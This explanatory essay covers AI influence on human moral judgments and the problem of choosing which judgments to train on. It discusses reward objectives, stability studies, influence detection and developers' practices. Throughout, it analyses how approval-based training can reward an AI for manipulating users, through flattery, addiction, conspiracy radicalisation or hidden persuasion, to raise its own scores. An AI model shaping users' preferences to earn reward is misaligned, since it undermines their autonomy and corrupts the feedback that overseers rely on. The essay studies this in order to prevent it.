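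Rewarding an AI for a person's approval also rewards it for producing that approval. If the person at the end scores every step, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even when the horizon is a single step. Once changed, Bob gives the step 100, whereas without influence he would have given 10 for being left alone, and this scoring ignores his original objection. For Derek, the best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last and then stop, presumably because he then regains his ambition in time to approve of the life he hated while living it.

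Scoring each step by the person's judgment at that step helps somewhat, because her first objection then counts once. But lasting approval can outweigh a one-off objection. Carroll and colleagues prove this for deterministic cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person gives higher scores on average after the change than any policy could earn from her without it, then every best policy includes the change over a long enough horizon. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points once and then gains one point per step raises the total score if there are more than 1,000 steps.

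The system can even gain by acting against the wishes of every version of the person. In another example, a person initially gives the system 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. After being influenced, she gives 25 and 20. Both versions prefer being left alone, but leaving her alone for three steps earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Ordinary comparisons would give some protection, because the extra 20 points cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula, but a thumbs-up button would not, since a person who has become easier to please presses it more often.

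A developer might try to prevent this by rewarding only the next step, so that the system gains nothing from a change that brings reward later. This works for Bob if he starts with his natural views. It doesn't prevent influence that works immediately, such as flattery or clickbait. A longer horizon can help with clickbait, because users who feel cheated come back less, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also allow a system to learn that addicting users increases its reward.

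It can also be unclear how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video separately, by its predicted effect on how long the user will stay, and keeps retraining the predictor on data from its latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Real sites are more complicated, and users change for other reasons too. Still, an AI company that repeatedly selected models by whether users return the next month could favor models that influence users gradually, even if it never trained a model on a long conversation.

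In the numerical loop between people and a model, retraining only preserved part of the model's influence. If training also rewards the approval this influence produces, it favours models that influence people more.

### Judgments without influence

The third baseline is what Ana would judge now if the system had never affected her. It allows for changes unrelated to the system, such as growing older or watching a friend recover from alcoholism. It also works well for Bob, who would have kept his natural views and given the conspiracy theories −100 each time. Carroll and colleagues use the term "natural reward evolution" for the way a person's reward functions would develop if the system took no action.

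Ana's "natural" views, the ones she would have formed without the assistant, would still have been influenced by other sources. She might have got her views on transplants from a radio host with less interest in the truth. The counterfactual removes only the assistant's influence, so it is a good baseline for finding out what the assistant did, but less obviously a good one for deciding what is fair.

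Deferring to the judgments people would have made without AI influence also excludes what they learn from AI. In the argument version, Ana would never have heard the argument about avoidable need, so the developer would have to discount a judgment she can defend in favour of one she has found reasons to give up. People use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change. If we judge these programs by what their users would have thought without them, we give a tutoring program no credit when it leads a student to love mathematics.

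The counterfactual also doesn't remove every reward for influence. Without the assistant, Derek would still want to be a poet, so by this baseline the best policy again pushes him into the life he will hate. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter rule, which lets the system seek approval at each step only if its policy doesn't change how the person's reward functions develop. This spares Derek, but in most of their examples it permits only doing nothing. Applied strictly to conversations about ethics, it would rule out offering Ana any argument that might persuade her.

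A developer also has to specify what "without the system" means. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content face the same problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, they have compared an algorithm with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform. For an assistant, the alternative could be a search engine, last year's model, a competitor's product or a conversation with a doctor. Ana might reach a different view in each case.

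Whichever alternative the developer picks, nobody can observe it in Ana, because she used the assistant. Comparing users with non-users can reveal average differences, but non-users may differ in other ways, and they talk with users and read what users write. As more people rely on assistants, fewer remain for comparison. If nearly everyone consults one, any estimate of what people would think without assistants describes a society that no longer exists and has to rely heavily on assumptions.

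### What every version of a person would accept

If no single version of a person deserves full authority, a developer could look for policies that every version accepts. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function, meaning every one the person has some chance of acquiring under some policy. From these policies, their ParetoUD objective selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

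They illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, even though doing so changes what Taylor wants. This is close to Pettigrew's requirement that a person approve of a nudge both before and after it, but it covers a whole series of actions.

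Suppose a model can respond to Ana by arguing for the kidney rule, arguing against it, setting out both sides, or saying nothing. The scores here are invented, with saying nothing at 0. The earlier Ana scores the case for the rule at −4 and the case against it at 4, and the later Ana scores them at 4 and −4. Both score a balanced answer at 1. It is the only option that both prefer to silence, so the model should give it.

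This result depends on which versions of Ana count. If an assistant could turn her into a fanatic, the fanatic is a reachable version of her, even if the assistant never creates that version. If the fanatic would rather the assistant stayed silent than mention the other side, the balanced answer fails too. A more persuasive system can therefore have fewer permissible actions, because it could create more people who would object. Some caution about highly persuasive systems is sensible, but it is strange to give a veto to someone who will exist only if the system misbehaves. A developer could exclude the fanatic, but would first need grounds for calling her views illegitimate.

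For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this as the main drawback of their proposal and suggest that developers reconsider whether to build a system that has no unambiguously good action available. Inaction is also hard to define once someone has asked an assistant a question. Refusing to discuss the kidney rule might suggest to Ana that the subject is shameful and would leave her with whatever she read last.

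Pettigrew has proposed a less restrictive way to handle a person's different selves, which is to take a weighted average of their utilities. In a simplified version for Bob, let w be the weight of natural Bob and 1 − w the weight of influenced Bob at every step. Showing conspiracy theories is better than leaving him alone if:

−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10w − 100(1 − w)

This holds when w is below about 0.65, so natural Bob needs nearly two thirds of the weight to protect himself. If influenced Bob doubled all his scores, natural Bob would need about 78%. The average therefore requires a common scale for the two Bobs as well as a choice of weights, and it favors a conspiracy theorist who feels strongly about everything. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it never compares one version's scores with another's.

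But weights allow a compromise. A developer who thought Ana's later view came partly from argument and partly from repetition could give it part of the weight, which no single baseline permits. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework makes significant progress, but they point out that it is unclear how to choose the weights, and that someone who reconsiders them at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also note that Paul did not find the proposal convincing.

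### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, when he starts with his natural views and the horizon is at least three steps, and for Derek, when he starts with his ambition to write.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show theories | Leave alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
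| Final reward | The person at the end | Show theories | Push until the last step | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push | Gives up improvement through AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Leave alone | Leave alone | May permit little except inaction |
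| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Push | Allows quick influence and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leave alone | Leave alone | May permit nothing but inaction |

Proposals to defer to an idealized judgment, such as Yudkowsky's, use a privileged reward. This approach is flawed both because someone must choose which reward to privilege and because a system that serves one version of a person may still turn that person into another, as Derek's case shows.

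Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Each flaw occurs in at least one of their simple examples, but nobody has measured how often it would occur with real users. Whether an outcome is undesirable is also partly a matter of judgment, and they say that readers may disagree with their verdicts. Developers' limited knowledge doesn't cause the problem, because it arises even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows everyone's reward functions and how these change.

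Carroll and colleagues also offer an informal interpretation of which objectives real training methods resemble. Training recommender systems with reinforcement learning resembles the real-time objective, because users react at each step with their current preferences. Standard RLHF can resemble the final reward if each word fragment counts as a step, because raters judge the whole answer after reading it. If each reply counts as a step, it can resemble the myopic reward, because training looks only one step ahead. In either case, training can reward flattery if it makes a rater approve of an answer.

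These matches depend on assumptions that rarely hold exactly. For example, the system would have to identify the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, and people in the same state would have to change in the same way. RLHF raters also often judge other people's conversations, in which case the system gains more by influencing the raters than by influencing the users. Without such assumptions, Carroll and colleagues expect the learned reward to mix the judgments of different people at different times. A developer who never chooses a baseline ends up with an unplanned mixture of this kind, which combines the judgments of people who have used an assistant for years with those of people who have just started.

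### Choosing a baseline by the kind of change

Later work has moved towards making the baseline depend on why a judgment changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which preference an AI system should follow when a person's moral preferences change significantly over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which a developer should ideally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which the developer may want to ignore. If the person's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow those decisions. If the change has a different cause, it may be better to use the decisions the person made when they considered all the information in front of them. Ignoring legitimate changes also harms the developer by reducing users' trust.

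*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalization doesn't solve the problem. Even a system that updates its picture of a user every day fails to account for how the user is changing, and for its own part in that change, if it treats the preferences it infers today as its target. Kanwal and Tran similarly warn that aligning a system with a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. They want alignment research to focus on regulating AI systems' influence on how people's preferences develop. This would make the choice of baseline less pressing, since there would be less bad influence to correct, but regulators would still have to decide which influence is bad.

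The reason Ana changed her mind largely determines which judgment to defer to. If she accepted an argument that she can state and defend, her later judgment deserves more deference, because deferring to the before-influence or no-influence judgment would discard what she learned. Those judgments are still useful for finding errors that the assistant's users have come to share with it.

If hidden persuasion or a missing option shaped someone's judgment, her earlier judgment is a reasonable substitute until the developer can tell her what happened and ask again. The substitute should be temporary, because keeping an old rating as a permanent target could lock in a view she would have outgrown even without the influence.

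If Ana is only repeating the assistant's phrases, that does not settle which of her judgments to defer to. Her earlier view may have had no better origin, and without the assistant's influence she would only be repeating someone else's phrases. A developer could give weight to both of her views, or train the model to treat the kidney rule as disputed. Ana would probably have preferred such a model to one that argued against her view, both before and after she was influenced.

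## Collecting and weighing judgments for retraining

Before a developer can match the baseline to the reason a judgment changed, someone has to notice the change and find out why it happened. Both are difficult because people often answer the same moral question differently on different days, even when no AI system has tried to influence them.

### How much judgments change anyway

*Moral Change or Noise?* measures this for kidney allocation. Participants chose which of two invented patients, described by eight features, should receive the only available kidney. The features included years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise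 repeated pairs. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and varied more when the features conflicted. Ana's question sets avoidable need against illness, so answers to it probably vary a lot.

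The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and checked how far the models from different sessions agreed. They then divided the participants into four groups:

| | Models agreed more across sessions | Models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers to repeated pairs | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

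People with steadier answers relied on fewer features over time. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures kept changing how much each feature counted. Perhaps they had not formed a view yet, or they answered carelessly. The choices fit all of these explanations, which the researchers call a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone.

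Instability also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady people than for the 147 steadiest. For a small language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the least steady group got worse as the training data got older.

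In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tried to find out whether people change their answers for reasons. They asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and to rate them again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings had changed, and 14% had moved from one side of the scale to the other. Most participants rated the dilemmas a third time a week after that. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

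### Finding influence and its causes

*Recording judgments before exposure.* An early record can show that Ana used to reject the kidney rule, even if she later misremembers her view, but it doesn't show why she changed her mind. Suppose 14% of people who don't use an assistant reverse their judgment over some period, and 26% of assistant users do. Then about half of the users' reversals would probably have happened without the assistant, and Ana's record doesn't show whether hers was one of them.

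Early records also cover only the questions the developer thought to ask, and asking them may itself affect people's later judgments. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Someone with no opinion about kidneys might form one to answer the first survey and then stick to it.

*Logging exposure.* With users' permission, a developer could record which model they used, how often and on what topics. From the logs, the developer can learn things Ana doesn't know, such as a deployer's hidden instruction or how many times she read the phrase "responsible recipients". A missing option is harder to find, because someone has to know what the assistant's lists left out. The logs also don't include conversations with other companies' assistants. The developer can't determine from logs what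 caused a change, since heavy users may have differed from light users from the start.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) shows that it is possible to search for harmful influence on a large scale. Anthropic and other researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a method designed to protect privacy. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's picture of reality, leading her to make value judgments that were not authentically hers, or leading her to act against her values. They found the severe forms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more often in personal areas such as relationships. These figures describe risk within conversations, not how many users' judgments changed.

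*Keeping an unexposed group.* A developer can estimate the average effect of an assistant by randomly choosing who uses it. Suppose 62% of the exposed group approve of the kidney rule and 50% of the unexposed group do. If the groups are large and do not influence each other, the assistant accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. With 100 in each, it is about 14 points, so the assistant might have had no effect.

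The 12 points are a net figure. The assistant may have led 12% of people to approve and nobody to stop approving, or it may have won over 20% and put off 8%. In the most extreme case that fits the figures, it won over 50% and put off 38%. The share of the exposed group's approvers who owe their approval to the assistant could therefore be anywhere from 19% (12 of 62) to 81% (50 of 62). The comparison doesn't show which approvers these are or whether they had good reasons.

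It would still matter for training. Suppose the same percentages of people preferred an answer that defends the rule to one that rejects it. The Bradley-Terry formula would score the two answers equally for the unexposed group, but would score the defence about half a point higher for the exposed group, entirely because of the assistant.

Keeping people away from assistants for years is impractical, so a developer could instead give a random group of users a version that sets out both sides and never recommends a rule. That would measure how the effects of the two versions differ, not the effect of using an assistant at all. In either design, people in the comparison group may talk with exposed users. If those conversations had raised the comparison group's approval from 45% to 50%, the assistant's real effect would be 17 points instead of 12. A comparison group therefore only approximates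 the no-influence counterfactual.

*Asking for reasons.* If Ana explains the argument about avoidable need and discusses an objection to it, a developer learns much more than from her choice alone. If she says that every possible rule counts drinking against patients, the developer learns that she hasn't considered a rule that doesn't. If she only repeats the assistant's phrases, the developer may be able to find them in the logs.

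But people may not know why they changed their minds, or even whether they did. In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, some participants who reported a change of mind had not changed any rating. A person influenced by hidden persuasion may also give excellent reasons, because the deployer chose them for her. The reasons people give are therefore better evidence of how well they can support a judgment than of what caused it.

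Asking the same question again after a delay helps to separate a settled view from a passing one. Suppose that Ana has an 85% chance of giving her usual answer each time she is asked. If the developer asks three times and takes the majority answer, that chance rises to about 94%. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation, but not of lasting influence. It would have missed the changes that Lyu and colleagues still found after two weeks.

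*Asking again after opposing arguments.* This works best when the unexposed group takes part too. Suppose both groups read the same written case for the rule, including the assistant's argument, and the same case against it. Three invented results would suggest different explanations for the original gap between 62% and 50%:

| Exposed group approves | Unexposed group approves | Likely explanation |
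|---|---|---|
| 62% | 61% | The argument also persuades people who never used the assistant |
| 51% | 50% | The influence depended on hearing one side |
| 62% | 51% | Something besides the written arguments keeps the gap open, such as repetition |

The first result would be the best evidence of learning, though an argument that persuades both groups can still be wrong. The third would be a reason for suspicion, but people may also understand an argument better from a conversation than from a page of text.

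*Weighting judgments.* During training, a developer can weight each comparison, so influenced judgments can count for less without being discarded. Suppose 900 of the people giving judgments have used the assistant and 100 have not, and that 62% of the first group and 50% of the second approve, as before. Counting everyone equally gives 60.8% approval. Giving the two groups equal total weight gives 56%. Using only the unexposed group gives 50%, but with a margin of error of about 10 points because that group is so small.

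Weighting the groups equally means that each exposed person counts one ninth as much as each unexposed person, which could be criticized as disrespectful. It also assumes that exposure makes a judgment worse. If the first result in the table is correct, the developer would be giving people's judgments less weight because they had heard a persuasive argument. Exposure is a reason to investigate a judgment, and the developer should weight the judgment according to what it finds.

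*Moral Change or Noise?* mentions methods that give recent choices more weight, which may suit legitimate changes, and methods that tolerate noisy feedback, which may suit random variation. Neither kind is a good remedy for hidden persuasion. Giving recent choices more weight would strengthen the persuasion's effect on training, and a method designed for random errors would probably not remove a shift that goes in the same direction for many people.

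### Updating a jury of reward models

Some recent proposals change how a system uses judgments as well as how a developer collects them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses lock-in. Freedman argues that if researchers had created AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the time, and people had used it as widely as they use language models today, those values would still be constraining us. Her method lets a system follow changing values without repeating the most expensive parts of training.

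A developer first collects comparisons from many people and learns a small set of basic reward functions, v₁ to v_K. Each person's own reward model is a weighted sum of them:

R = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K

Each person has their own weights on a shared set of basic functions. For each question, a language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. From time to time, the developer asks new people a small set of questions and fits only their weights, which takes far less data and computing than starting again. The developer then adds the new people's reward models to the jury and, in one version of the method, removes the oldest ones.

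Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury can differ from the current population:

difference ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

Here ω is the number of periods whose jurors remain on the jury, and δ is the most that the population's values can move in one period. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is the error from jurors whose views are out of date. When ω is 5 and δ is 0.02, this term is 0.04. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger but less current.

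She tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set by hand how much each group cared about six moral concerns, such as equality, authority and purity. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time, and juries from different centuries usually chose different answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. These results show that the method can work when people's values differ along dimensions it already contains, but not how well it would track real people's values.

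The method cannot distinguish learning from influence. Freedman deliberately leaves open whether a population's values shift because individuals change their minds or because different individuals join it. In either case, the method doesn't record the cause, since it stores only a time and a set of weights for each juror. If a hidden campaign persuaded many people to accept the kidney rule, the new jurors would accept it too. The jury would then match the population well, which is how the method measures success.

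Freedman's method could also misrepresent a change in belief as a change in weights. In the earlier example, an argument changed what Ana believed about patients who drank, whereas repetition changed the weight she gave each consideration. The method keeps the description of each answer fixed, so it has to represent both changes as new weights. If people started to care about something the basic functions don't capture, the method could only approximate that concern, so the basic functions could cause a limited lock-in of their own.

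The jury's options can also be incomplete, since it can choose only among the candidates that a language model writes. Freedman wants these to cover a wide range of views but leaves better ways of ensuring this to later work. In her test, Claude Opus 5 wrote all the candidates.

The method would still help a developer look for influence. Suppose approval of the kidney rule among new jurors jumps from 50% to 62%, and the jury is made up of equally large groups from the five most recent periods. Approval across the whole jury would rise to only 52.4% in the first period and reach 62% in the fifth. This would give the developer time to investigate, though it would delay well-founded changes just as much. Because each juror has a separate reward model, a developer could also record each juror's exposure to AI, hold the vote once with everyone and once with only unexposed jurors, and look more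 closely at questions on which the winner changed.

### Limiting influence before it reaches the data

Kanwal and Tran would have the system limit its own influence on people. Under their proposal, constructive alignment, it tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within limits on how it may change her. They sketch five limits but do not test them:

- The system should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
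- She should approve of how things went when she looks back at the end.
- The system should not change her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on changing preferences is the most relevant to collecting judgments. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀. The distance between them at time t is:

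Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

As in the model by Carroll and colleagues, θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t. Kanwal and Tran set one limit on Δ(t) at every step and another on its sum over all steps.

In the earlier example of gradual influence, an assistant moved Ana from 4 to 8 in eight half-point steps. Suppose that under the baseline she would have stayed at 4. Her distance from the baseline then grows from 0.5 to 4, and the eight distances add up to 18. If the limit at each step is 1, the assistant exceeds it in the third conversation, when the distance reaches 1.5, so the limit works against gradual influence of this kind. The formula limits how far Ana may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed.

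A lasting change also adds to the sum at every later step. If a good argument permanently moved Ana by one point, it would add 1 each time, and the assistant would exceed the total limit of 18 after 19 steps, although her view had changed only once. The formula could also miss an unpredictable influence because it compares averages. If an assistant were equally likely to move Ana two points up or two points down, her expected judgment would stay the same.

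None of the limits separates a good moral argument from repetition that has the same effect. The limit on factual errors would help with the missing option, because Ana wrongly believes that every rule counts drinking. But Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from that limit, and repeating "responsible recipients" may give her no false belief about the facts. Her approval at the end doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant may have helped produce it.

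Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, though they suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. They accept that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because changing those preferences may be what helps. A developer who adopted the proposal would therefore still have to decide which changes are improvements. Even without agreement on that, the comparison with a baseline policy could be useful. Like the comparison between exposed and unexposed groups, it would let the developer measure how much a system changes people's judgments before those judgments are used in training.

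### What developers say they do

OpenAI already collects some of the information that these procedures need. Participants in its 2025 study of the Model Spec explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added criteria of their own. They also varied in how much they used AI, so OpenAI could compare the rankings of heavy and light users. This comparison would not show whether AI use caused any difference.

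The published account mentions no correction for the influence of OpenAI's models on participants. It acknowledges that the methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time, and that participants needed more context and more time to deliberate. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the participants. Models had a large part in turning people's views into proposals. In one of the two methods for doing this, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, drafted changes and tested them. The other method began with a researcher, who could notice things that the automated method missed.

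OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company receives public feedback on the Spec through forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. Most updates come from this feedback, problems found inside the company, policy changes, and new products or capabilities. The list doesn't include evidence about how models have influenced the people giving feedback.

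OpenAI tries to limit some influence at its source. It promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. If OpenAI keeps these promises, it is less likely to deliberately persuade Ana for its own benefit. The first promise doesn't cover instructions from other companies that build products on OpenAI's models, and neither promise covers phrases or omissions that nobody planned.

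Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't rely only on human feedback to train Claude, but also has Claude criticise and revise its own answers using the principles in a written constitution. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it helps people give useful feedback. Even useful feedback may reflect Claude's influence, for example if someone who has used Claude for years has come to find its way of discussing a moral question natural.

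Earlier models also had a more direct role. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. Enterprise AI World reports that Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. An earlier model can therefore affect the rules for a later one without first changing users' minds. If the company records what each model suggested, this influence is easier to trace than influence that passes through millions of users.

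Research on Claude conversations suggests that users' approval may not reveal bad influence. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that users may rate conversations with such influence positively. The researchers also examined a preference model, which scores answers during training. According to The Decoder, it sometimes scored answers that could undermine a user's judgment above available alternatives that would not, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers warn that standard training may not reliably reduce the problem if the preference data mainly capture short-term satisfaction. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because they would still leave out the longer-term effects on users.
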